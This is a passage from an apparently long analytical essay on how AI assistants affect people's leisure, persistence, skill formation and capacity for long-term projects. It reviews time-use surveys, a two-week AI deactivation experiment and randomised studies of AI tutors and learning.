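The Bun rewrite is good evidence that AI can save a busy expert time, but weaker evidence that it can help people who lack money or training. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely writes that such a project still needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Gergely expects simpler projects to cost much less, but the $165,000 for Bun is about a year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier American company.

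The mathematics cost far more. OpenAI executives said the Navier–Stokes work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents also ran on a model the public could not use. For now, the most dramatic gains have gone to people who already had skill and money. Joan's tram history would be a better test of the wider claim, since transcribing old council minutes takes more patience than expertise and costs little to automate.

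### Leisure as the purpose of saving labour

Suppose Joan's assistant frees up her evening and she spends it with friends. Some optimists would count that as a success even if she never writes her book. People have long used labour-saving machines to avoid work, and few wanted the work back. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, relays two of his examples of people welcoming an end to work: retirement and the abolition of child labour.

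The economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known prediction of this kind in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He expected technical progress to free people from economic need, leaving them with the "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom. But he thought that for a long time people would still need some work to be happy, and suggested sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

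Project Syndicate noted in 2014 that developed countries were about as rich as Keynes had expected, but without the short working week. Most people with jobs still worked around 40 hours a week, and hours had not fallen since the early 1980s, although people did take longer holidays. More productive machines do not automatically bring more leisure, so both sides should be cautious about predicting what people will do with the time that assistants save.

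The leisure argument is strongest as a point about what counts as a loss. It applies when the residents of a town could build a flood barrier but prefer longer holidays, because they have made a choice and can change their minds after a bad winter. If nobody in the town can design a barrier any more, the town has lost collective capacity. The argument still applies if the residents knowingly accepted that risk, but skills can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up.

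### Earlier fears about new technology

People have often feared that a new technology would ruin minds and habits. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes eighteenth-century worries about "reading mania" among novel readers. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking, though many parents today would be very happy for their child to listen to a radio play. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency, and his work helped bring in laws restricting them. Similar fears followed about television, video games and social media.

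Orben divides the cycle into four stages. People start to worry about a technology and link it to some change they already dislike. Politicians take up the cause, which makes them look protective, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory from the previous technology to build on, so they start again with basic questions. Before they have answered them, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

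*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some present concerns about AI may fade, as concerns about early portable cameras did. A series of exaggerated alarms is a reason to ask for good evidence before believing the next one.

The history of alarms about new technologies is not a reason to assume that the next alarm is false. In Orben's account, people usually stop worrying about a technology because a new one distracts them, not because anyone has shown that the old one was harmless. Orben expects genuinely harmful technologies to appear eventually and wants researchers to work faster, because a technology is much harder to control once a society has arranged itself around it. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. That is a reason to discount both the alarm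 of people who have never used an assistant and the confidence of people who use one every day.

The older fears were also mostly about children's leisure. The worry about the engineer and her pump is that an adult learns less at work because a machine does the part of the job she used to learn from. Radio could distract children from their homework but couldn't do it for them, so its history has little bearing on this worry.

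### What people still have to do

The main objection to the optimistic case is that long projects need more than effort. People also have to choose a goal, judge whether the work is good, and keep supporting it, sometimes for decades.

People made many choices in both 2026 projects. OpenAI staff picked the Millennium problems after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed the most useful ideas between groups. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and correcting the process when it went wrong.

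The results were unusually easy to judge because Lean can check a proof and Bun already had tests that made more than a million checks. Even so, 19 known faults got past the tests, and the team later fixed them. A flood barrier has no equivalent test until a severe storm, so a town needs people who can tell a good design from a bad one beforehand.

The barrier also needs twenty years of support. An AI could produce the drawings in a day, but the farmers upstream might still refuse to give up their land. For some projects, optimists can fairly reply that if AI and better machines cut construction from twenty years to five, the town will hold fewer elections and have less time to change its mind before the work is done. But faster construction doesn't help much with maintenance, which never ends, or with disagreements about who should bear the burden.

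Someone can also take away an ability that a machine supplies. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and some of the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company complied by switching both models off for every customer. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that access had returned, but that the government might intervene again. Sumner, who used a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of the Bun rewrite, had finished a month before the order.

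A gap of a few weeks would hardly matter to a twenty-year project, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A project can also lose human abilities when engineers retire or take better jobs, but an order can remove the same AI ability from everyone on the same day. That would do the most damage where people had stopped learning to manage without it.

Researchers may also hesitate to rely on a supplier that competes with them. OpenAI's rumours turned out to be about work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing their work or looking up any particular user's data, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute led Axios to ask whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

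### Achievement when machines do the work

Even if the machines never fail, people may lose something by not doing the work themselves. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is an important part of a meaningful life and that automation makes it harder to attain. They judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, how far the person caused it by more than luck, how much effort, time or attention they committed to it, and how freely they did it. None of the four is decisive alone, so running a marathon at gunpoint is still quite an achievement.

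They think automation weakens the first three. Someone who used to make a product and now maintains the machine that makes it contributes something less valuable. Someone who follows a route planned by an algorithm has less to work out. And because automation is meant to shift work to machines, it weakens the connection between what people do and what results.

People who direct machines keep more of the credit, but sometimes not all of it. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its designers built a system that learned to play, but its moves surprised them, so the winning moves were not really theirs. By this standard, Sumner has a good claim to credit for the Bun rewrite, because he set the rules and corrected the process throughout. OpenAI's staff have a weaker claim to the idea behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

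Danaher and Nyholm accept that difficulty for its own sake adds nothing, and finding an easier way can itself be an achievement. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, points out that their thesis could mean either that automation removes some opportunities for achievement or that it leaves fewer overall. The examples support only the first, milder claim. Nobody was going to rewrite Bun by hand, so automating the rewrite didn't take that opportunity from anyone.

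Losing achievement is also different from losing collective capacity, since a town could get an excellent barrier that nobody in it feels proud of. But losing that pride may reduce capacity later, because people spend years learning difficult things partly in the hope of doing something that matters. Lee retired in 2019, saying he could not be at the top even if he became number one. The mathematician Hannah Fry, who worked on the Navier–Stokes equations for her doctorate, told the magazine Plus that she was "taking a moment to mourn the equations". If enough young people conclude that mathematics is finished as a human pursuit, fewer will be able to judge what the machines produce. Two people's reactions can't show that this is happening, and people kept playing in chess clubs after computers could beat the best players.

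### Purpose when nobody needs the effort

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) considers an extreme version of the optimists' case, in which people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental" and asks what would give life meaning in it.

In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) describes Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of redundancy. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid jobs. Bostrom considers this fairly manageable, since a society could teach people to live well without jobs, through art, sport, friendship, nature and conversation. In "deep redundancy", even the things people do for their own benefit lose their practical purpose. People would not need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their bodies during sleep, or to study if a machine could write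 knowledge directly into their brains.

Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He thinks such lives could be full of pleasure and beauty, and that an AI could design challenges for people who want them, which he calls "artificial purpose". People could also give each other reasons to act. Arena Magazine describes his idea of a "gift of purpose", which comes from a friend who needs one particular person to do something. If a retired tram driver wanted Joan herself to write down his stories, she would have a reason to do it no matter how well her assistant wrote.

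A harder objection comes from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. People in a deep utopia could not do that. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds the discussion rich but inconclusive, because Bostrom never explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure.

The main difficulty in applying Bostrom's argument to collective capacity is his starting point. He imagines a world where the flood barrier has already been built and will be maintained forever, so people can safely lose the ability to run long projects. His optimism about that world offers little reassurance about the period before it, when people still depend on each other to build the barrier and so still need that ability.

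### What the two sides dispute

Both sides accept that assistants can save effort, but they disagree about how people will use the time saved. The optimistic case depends on people spending a reasonable share of it on projects, relationships or rest that they value. If better entertainment absorbs most of it, people like Joan will have more free evenings but won't finish more books.

They also disagree about whether getting help weakens people's effort, so that they give up sooner or do worse when they next work alone. If it does, people save time now but lose some ability later. Otherwise, they can use help and still manage without it when they have to.

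A third disagreement is about whether people endorse their choices. Joan's evening with a film supports the leisure argument if she is glad of it afterwards and would choose it again, but it counts against the assistant if she keeps wishing she had spent such evenings differently. We can't tell which is true from her request at the time, because it would be the same either way.

Finally, a change in individuals may not produce the same change in their community. A town of people who rarely finish anything could still get its barrier if a few engineers, a stubborn council and some capable machines complete the project. In the knowledge-collapse model, everyone makes a sensible choice, but the community still ends up knowing less.

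## Where the time saved by AI goes

Optimists expect people to spend a fair share of the time AI saves them on something they value. Americans aged 15 and over already averaged 5.2 hours of leisure a day in 2025, and they spent 2.6 of those hours watching television, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). They spent 35 minutes a day socialising, down from 41 in 2015, and 37 minutes on games and leisure computing, up from 25. ChatGPT existed for only the last three of those ten years, so much of the shift may have nothing to do with AI.

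AI saves little time by comparison. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports a survey in which American workers estimated that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% in late 2024. In a 40-hour week, that is 53 minutes, or about a third of the time the average American spends watching television in a day. An extra 53 minutes a week probably wouldn't determine whether Joan writes her book.

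But few workers are close to this average. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 38,375 American adults and found that 55% of workers do not use AI regularly. Another 9% say it saves them eight or more hours a week, and this group accounts for more than half of the hours saved. Eight hours a week is about 400 hours a year, which is enough to write a book. The people who save the most time tend to have more education, higher incomes and more senior jobs, so what they do with it may not be typical.

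### Slack and longer hours at work

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) studied what happens to the time AI saves workers in Korea. In May and June 2025, the two Bank of Korea economists surveyed 5,512 workers about their main tasks and asked how AI had changed the time each task took. They also asked workers to estimate their current output, taking their output before AI as 100.

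Workers who had used AI in the past week said it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them saved almost nothing, while a few saved more than 20%. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4%.

Workers who saved more time did not increase their output more. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, which indicates almost no linear relationship. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as "on-the-job leisure", meaning breaks and idle time during paid hours. This leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work, or about half an hour a week. Workers who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even after allowing for changes in output.

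Average output could have risen even if the correlation is near zero, because AI could raise everyone's output by the same amount, however much time each person saved. People are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI, and random errors in their guesses would hide a real relationship. The finding is better evidence that workers keep some of the time they save than that employers gain nothing.

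Workers can't easily use time saved in this way for their own projects. An engineer who fixes a pump 20 minutes sooner is still at the pumping station. She can have a coffee, or write a note about the fault if she wants to or her employer asks for one.

In the United States, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found longer hours in the occupations where AI is most useful. They ranked occupations by their exposure to generative AI and used diaries from the American Time Use Survey to compare 2022 with 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Relative to workers in an occupation a quarter of the way up the ranking, those three quarters of the way up gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure. These estimates come from the December 2025 version. An earlier version gave 3.15 and 3.20 hours, according to the website Blanquivioletas.

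Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations. If AI makes an hour of work more productive, people have a reason to work longer hours, and wages did rise in the occupations that AI complements. AI also makes it easier for employers to monitor effort. Finally, workers with little bargaining power can't turn higher productivity into shorter hours, because the gains go to their employers or to customers.

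A change of 3.75 hours a week is a lot to attribute to ChatGPT in its first year. Even if a third of workers in the more exposed occupation had started using it and nobody in the less exposed one had, each new user would have had to work 11 extra hours a week to produce that change. Employers might have raised their expectations of everyone, including people who didn't use AI. But the study measures how exposed an occupation is, not whether anyone in it used AI, so anything else that lengthened office workers' hours in 2023 could account for part of the result.

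The same paper's longer comparison is more believable. It covers 2004 to 2023 and measures exposure to AI in general, using the text of patents and job descriptions. The same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week and 1.55 fewer hours of leisure. Comparing each occupation only with itself over time reduces the increase in work to 1.15 hours. Both comparisons leave out the technology sector.

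The leisure people lost was mostly time away from screens, such as relaxing, socialising and travelling, while their screen time hardly changed. Civic activity, which includes volunteering, rose slightly with exposure to AI. This is weak evidence against the pessimists, since volunteers are the sort of people who campaign for long-term projects such as flood barriers.

### More leisure browsing at home

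Employers have less say over what people do at home, so people's behavior there should better reflect how they choose to use their time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses records from Comscore, which tracks browsing on the home computers of people who agree to it. The records cover more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024, and the main comparison uses 42,886 of them. The researchers had a language model label 160,000 websites by their main use. Search engines, shops and school sites counted as productive, Facebook and Twitch as leisure, and YouTube as mixed.

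Comparing ChatGPT users with everyone else would be misleading, because someone who loses her job might start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend her days differently. Blank and colleagues therefore needed an "instrument", something that made a household more likely to try ChatGPT but had no other effect on how its browsing changed.

The researchers looked at each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more of their time on sites such as Wikipedia or Quizlet had more to gain from ChatGPT, because it could later do most of what visitors came to those sites for. The researchers compared these households with others of similar age and income in the same area, and adjusted for the broad topics each had browsed.

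A household one standard deviation (a measure of how much households typically differ) higher on this measure was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and its leisure browsing grew by about 4% more. If ChatGPT caused all of that extra growth, the additional 2.5 households in every 100 that tried it must have more than doubled their leisure browsing on average.

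The resulting estimate is that leisure browsing increased by a factor of roughly 4.5 (about 150 log points). Leisure's share of all browsing rose by about 30 percentage points, and productive browsing, including time on ChatGPT, did not measurably change.

The estimate applies only to households that tried ChatGPT because it suited what they already did online. It doesn't cover households that would have tried it anyway, perhaps because someone had used it at work, or households that would never have tried it.

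Even for those households, the estimate is very imprecise. Given the paper's margins of error, leisure browsing could have risen to anywhere from 1.1 to about 18 times its previous level. Productive browsing could have fallen by more than 60% or nearly tripled, so "unchanged" means only that the researchers couldn't detect a change. The rise in leisure's share is more certain, at between 16 and 45 percentage points.

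Because so few households tried ChatGPT as a result of their earlier browsing, the method also magnifies the effect of any other cause of a difference in leisure browsing about 40 times. Children growing older could be one such cause. Many of the sites that ChatGPT can replace are homework sites, and a child who used them in 2021 was three years older by 2024. Teenagers aged 15 to 19 spend an hour and a half a day on games and leisure computing, more than any other age group in the American Time Use Survey. Blank and colleagues found no sign that the households were already diverging in the year before ChatGPT's release, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this explanation.

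Another difficulty is that leisure's share of browsing can rise even if chores take as long as before. Suppose a household spends 10 hours a week on online chores and 2 on online leisure. If its leisure browsing grows by a factor of 4.5, to 9 hours, and its chores still take 10, leisure rises from 17% of its browsing to 47%, which matches the paper's 30-point rise. But the seven extra hours can't have come from the chores.

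The extra hours must have come from activities the researchers didn't measure, since the data exclude phones and everything people do offline. A family that used to watch films on a television and now watches them on a laptop has no more leisure than before. But if it gave up seven hours of choir practice, it has lost something that matters to other people too.

Blank and colleagues infer from this pattern that ChatGPT let people get more done in the same time, and they estimate the gain in efficiency at 76% to 176%. They used rainy weather, which keeps people indoors, to estimate how households' browsing changes when they spend more time online. Normally, productive and leisure browsing both grow, though leisure grows faster. Given how much leisure browsing rose among ChatGPT adopters, productive browsing should have nearly tripled, but it stayed level.

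That range depends heavily on assumptions about how people value their time. Other assumptions that the researchers consider possible bring it down to about 1%. It is also a "scaled" figure, which measures how much less time people spend on chores because the chores are faster, not how much faster the chores become. The paper's preferred assumptions imply that chores become more than 30 times as fast. That is hard to believe as an average for the ChatGPT of 2024, and suggests that the 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing is overestimated or has another cause.

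In the half-hours when people visited ChatGPT, they spent about 80% of their browsing time on productive sites, especially search engines and school platforms. Among households that adopted it, the share of browsing on search sites fell by about 18 points and the share on games rose by about 10. Browsing on education and job-search sites did not change significantly. In Stanford's *AI's big productivity boost?*, Blank offers an optimistic reading, that people finish tedious tasks faster, and a pessimistic one, that they don't seem to spend the extra time learning new skills.

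These data would capture almost none of Joan's work on her book. Reading about trams on Facebook would count as leisure, and shopping for shoes would count as productive. Writing a chapter in a word processor without opening a website wouldn't count at all.

### Two weeks without AI

Taking assistants away from people who already rely on them avoids some of these problems. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

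Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. That is a small effect, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. People in the 14-day group also saw others in person more often and felt they had more social support.

The difference between the groups in time spent socialising was not statistically significant over the whole period (p = 0.077, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time), but it widened significantly as the days went on. The researchers found no significant effect on working time, emotional state or wider psychological well-being. At the follow-up, the 14-day group felt more competent and more in control of their lives, though neither difference had appeared at the end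 of the experiment.

People socialised more without assistants, whereas they should have socialised less if assistants simply freed up time for friends. Asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the 14-day group said they had turned to friends, family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Others said they spent less time on their devices. Joan might ask a retired driver which depot the number 6 tram used and stay for tea, whereas with an assistant she would get the answer at home.

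People may not notice that they have stopped asking each other questions. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a report for the polling company Gallup, Kemp (2026) finds that frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most say AI has not changed how much they collaborate. This result and Zhao's could both be right, because Kemp's respondents were describing their work, while Zhao's participants were describing their whole lives.

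The researchers found no effect on working time. If AI had been saving these people several hours of work a week, they should have had to work longer without it. They may instead have got less done, or used up slack of the kind Suh and Oh describe. The researchers didn't measure output, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

This experiment is the best evidence so far on cause and effect, but it has weaknesses. Every participant was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excludes the people who depend on it most. In the 14-day group, 14% dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group, who could earn only a much smaller bonus. Only 81% of those who stayed in the 14-day group fully kept to the rules. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI when they reported their own loneliness.

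Two weeks is also too short to learn much about long projects. Someone who loses an assistant may need a month to find another way of working, and being more or less sociable for two weeks makes little difference to a book that takes three years to write.

### Why home and work differ

When AI saves an hour at work, the employer can fill it with another task, whereas people choose how to use an hour saved at home. That may explain why Jiang and colleagues found longer working hours in jobs more exposed to AI, while Blank and colleagues found more leisure browsing. In Korea, many workers seem to have kept some of the time they saved because their employers expected a fixed amount of output. If employers learn how quickly AI can do a task, they may start to expect more.

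The studies also count different things. An American who finishes a report early but stays at her desk until five would probably still record the afternoon as work in her diary. On a Korean survey, she would have to leave out the idle time. The diaries also cover a person's whole day, while the browsing records cover only a home computer. The results of both American studies would fit a woman who works two hours longer each week, gives up an evening with friends, and spends more of her remaining free time on her laptop.

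Where the studies overlap, they suggest that people spend less time with others when they use AI. Jiang and colleagues found less socialising in occupations more exposed to AI, and Zhao and colleagues found more contact when people gave up AI. The difference is a few minutes a day, and socialising was already declining across the country. Even a small loss can matter, because a town can't agree on where to put a flood barrier unless its residents talk to each other, and they find it easier to talk if they already meet for other reasons.

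No study here measured whether people spend the saved time on long projects. The findings also don't show that people are wasting it, since rest can be a good use of time.

### How to measure time spent on long projects

Existing surveys record people's activities, but not which activities are part of the same project. The American Time Use Survey interviews each person once, about a single day, and records only the main thing they were doing at any time. If Joan writes one evening a fortnight, her diary has a one in fourteen chance of including any writing. Even if it did, it wouldn't show whether those two hours went into a book she had worked on for years or one she was about to abandon.

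In a better study, researchers would recruit adults who each name a project that will take at least a year, such as writing a book, earning a qualification or restoring a boat, and agree in advance on what would count as finishing it. They would then randomly assign participants to use an ordinary assistant, an assistant that asks about the project once a week, or no assistant.

Hours alone would be a poor measure of success, since an assistant that lets Joan finish her book in half the time has helped her. The researchers would therefore need judges to assess each project's progress without knowing which group its owner is in, as well as diaries covering time on phones, on computers and offline. Every few months, they would ask people whether they still wanted to finish, to distinguish someone who has decided that a boat isn't worth restoring from someone who keeps meaning to get back to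 it. In the last month, everyone would work without an assistant, to show whether those who had used one could still manage alone.

Such a study is feasible but expensive. If 30% of people would finish without an assistant, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. If a third dropped out during the year, they would have to recruit about 530 per group. Paying one group $40 a week to avoid AI, as Zhao and colleagues did, would cost about $1.1 million.

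Letting everyone keep their assistant and varying only whether it asks about the project would cost much less, but it would test one feature of the assistant's design, not the effect of having an assistant. To study shared projects, such as a village hall or a local archive, researchers would have to assign whole clubs or towns to each experimental group, because one member's assistant affects what the others have to do.

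Governments could also add a question to their existing surveys, asking whether each activity was part of something the person expects to take more than a year. With about 6,100 interviews a year, the American survey could then track how much time people spend on long projects, though it couldn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes.

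## Whether AI help weakens persistence and skill

Free time doesn't help people reach a long-term goal if they give up when the work gets difficult. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total to test whether a few minutes of AI help makes people give up sooner once the help ends.

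### Three experiments on giving up

In the first experiment, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems online, some as simple as 5/6 − 1/3 and others with three steps. The researchers randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant, GPT-5, in a panel beside the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

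People could skip any problem by pressing a button. Wrong answers carried no penalty and everyone got the same pay, so somebody who was stuck could have typed in a guess. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a decision to stop trying and use it to measure persistence. But people also have more reason to skip problems they find harder, so skipping doesn't measure persistence alone.

While people had the assistant, they solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group. After they lost access to it, they solved 57% of the problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

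Part of this gap may have come from how the researchers excluded participants. To leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with an assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with a check for inattention, the rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The exclusions therefore removed many of the weakest people from the control group but few from the AI group.

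The second experiment fixed this problem. Its 667 participants first did three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who got none right, which removed similar shares of both groups. This time the control group also had a side panel. It showed worked examples that everyone had already seen, and it too disappeared before the last three problems. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap in skipping fell from 9 points to 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

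The third experiment used reading questions like those in American college entrance tests. People answered five questions, with or without the assistant, and then three alone. The researchers also counted an answer as a skip if it came within five seconds, because nobody could have read the text that quickly.

| Experiment | People counted | Solved alone: AI group / control | Skipped alone: AI group / control |
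|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with the fix | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Skipped problems count as unsolved, so extra skipping may explain part of the gap in solving. In each experiment, the gap in skipping is about half as large as the gap in solving. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, about half of the gap in solving would remain.

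The evidence on persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The selection problem affects the first experiment, and the second, the largest, found no clear difference in skipping. The remaining evidence is the reading experiment, whose result depends on about 20 skipped questions in one group and two or three in the other.

The evidence that people in the AI group did worse alone is stronger, because the result appeared in all three experiments. But they may have learned less without losing any ability they already had. The control group had worked through all the earlier fraction problems by hand, and one of the three final problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one. Someone who had copied the answer earlier was effectively working on that problem for the first time.

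### Answers and hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants who had the assistant how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems they later worked on alone and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

This doesn't show that asking for answers caused the losses, because people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who is tired or bored is more likely to ask for the answer and more likely to skip a problem later. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the assistant, solved 89% of the final problems. They had practised much as the control group had, but the control group solved only 77%, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The groups' scores on the three easy fractions at the start did not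 differ significantly, but such a short test would miss many differences in ability or mood.

Randomly giving people different kinds of assistant avoids this problem. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. It covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with textbooks and notes, others used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and a third group used a version that teachers had helped to prepare, with instructions to give hints.

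During practice, students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. When Bastani and colleagues took the assistants away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The tutoring version largely prevented this loss, but its users didn't have a comparable lead when they worked alone. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to what students had learned.

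*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identifies six experiments, including its own, that randomly steered some learners towards using the same AI tool for help with their own work. Some experiments used tools that withheld answers, while others gave learners written guidance or made them take notes. Four of the six designs raised later test scores, while the other two, which sounded just as sensible, made no measurable difference. These results are better evidence that the kind of help matters than Liu and colleagues' comparison.

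### Tutors that students ignore

People also have to be willing to use a tutor that only gives hints. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which the researchers had set to coach without giving answers. Over a school year, scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. That is similar to the gain from Khan Academy without AI.

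Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised. Students asked for its help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made mistakes. Chalkbeat reports that many sent off-topic messages or tried to get it to give them the answers. According to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), students in a separate study in two school districts used an AI tutor so little that the researchers couldn't tell whether it worked.

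Other AI tutors have had better results. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial in which British teenagers revising for science exams with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those revising as usual. However, 31% of the students missed the final test, and more of the absentees were in the control group than in the AI group. *StudentBench* (2026) found that adults preparing for an American graduate admissions test learned as much from an AI tutor as from a human one. The study had no group practising alone, so it can't show how much either tutor added, and it measured learning only straight afterwards.

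An adult like Joan is even freer than a schoolchild to ignore a tutor. If she asks one assistant to write a chapter and it responds with a question about her argument, she can open another that will write the chapter.

### Experiments where AI users did as well or better

Contractor and Reyes ran their own experiment and found that an ordinary chatbot helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT, and those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

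Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the test rules. Leaving out everyone who admitted it roughly halves the gain. A week later, nobody was seen breaking the rules or admitted to it.

These students used AI very differently from the people doing fractions. Of those who used it, only 9% (about seven students) had it simply do the work, while 61% used it mainly to explain things or otherwise help with their own work. They had good reasons to use it this way, since their pay depended on their performance and most of them used the full 35 minutes with or without AI. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people earned the same whatever they learned and could leave sooner if they copied.

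Outside a laboratory, students can also use AI to finish their work early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed a commercial mathematics website for almost three years after ChatGPT's release and concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. The study was observational, but it compared problems that AI could easily solve with ones it couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Contractor and Reyes also cite research on Chinese secondary students in which AI mainly harmed those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as their classmates scored equally well in exams.

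Payment may also have affected the results of another experiment. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to work out what had gone wrong in a business and explain it in an email to a fictional boss. The best performers earned about $18, more than fifteen hours' pay at the minimum wage. People with an AI assistant wrote much better replies. When they then had to explain the cause of the problem without it, they did no worse than the control group, and those with less education did slightly better. But these questions were about the same business problem, so the answers show that people understood the reply they had sent but don't establish whether they could have solved a new problem alone.

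Some studies that found no clear effect may still have missed a loss of skill. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proofs in which 75 randomly chosen students got an AI support system earlier than the other 78. Their homework scores rose by about 2.6 points. On an exam without AI, they scored about 2.5 points lower than the others after adjusting for an earlier exam, but the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI helped people play a game better but made no reliable difference once they played alone, and those who did best with the AI tended to do worse without it.

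Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and later tested them without it. On average, AI raised scores on those later tests by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Many of the experiments used tutors designed for learning, so the average is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants. It is still evidence against the idea that AI help generally makes people less able.

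### Learning and losing skills at work

Most workers learn as a side effect of getting a job done. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this kind of learning in 52 mostly junior software engineers, who had to write two pieces of code with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow, but also encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

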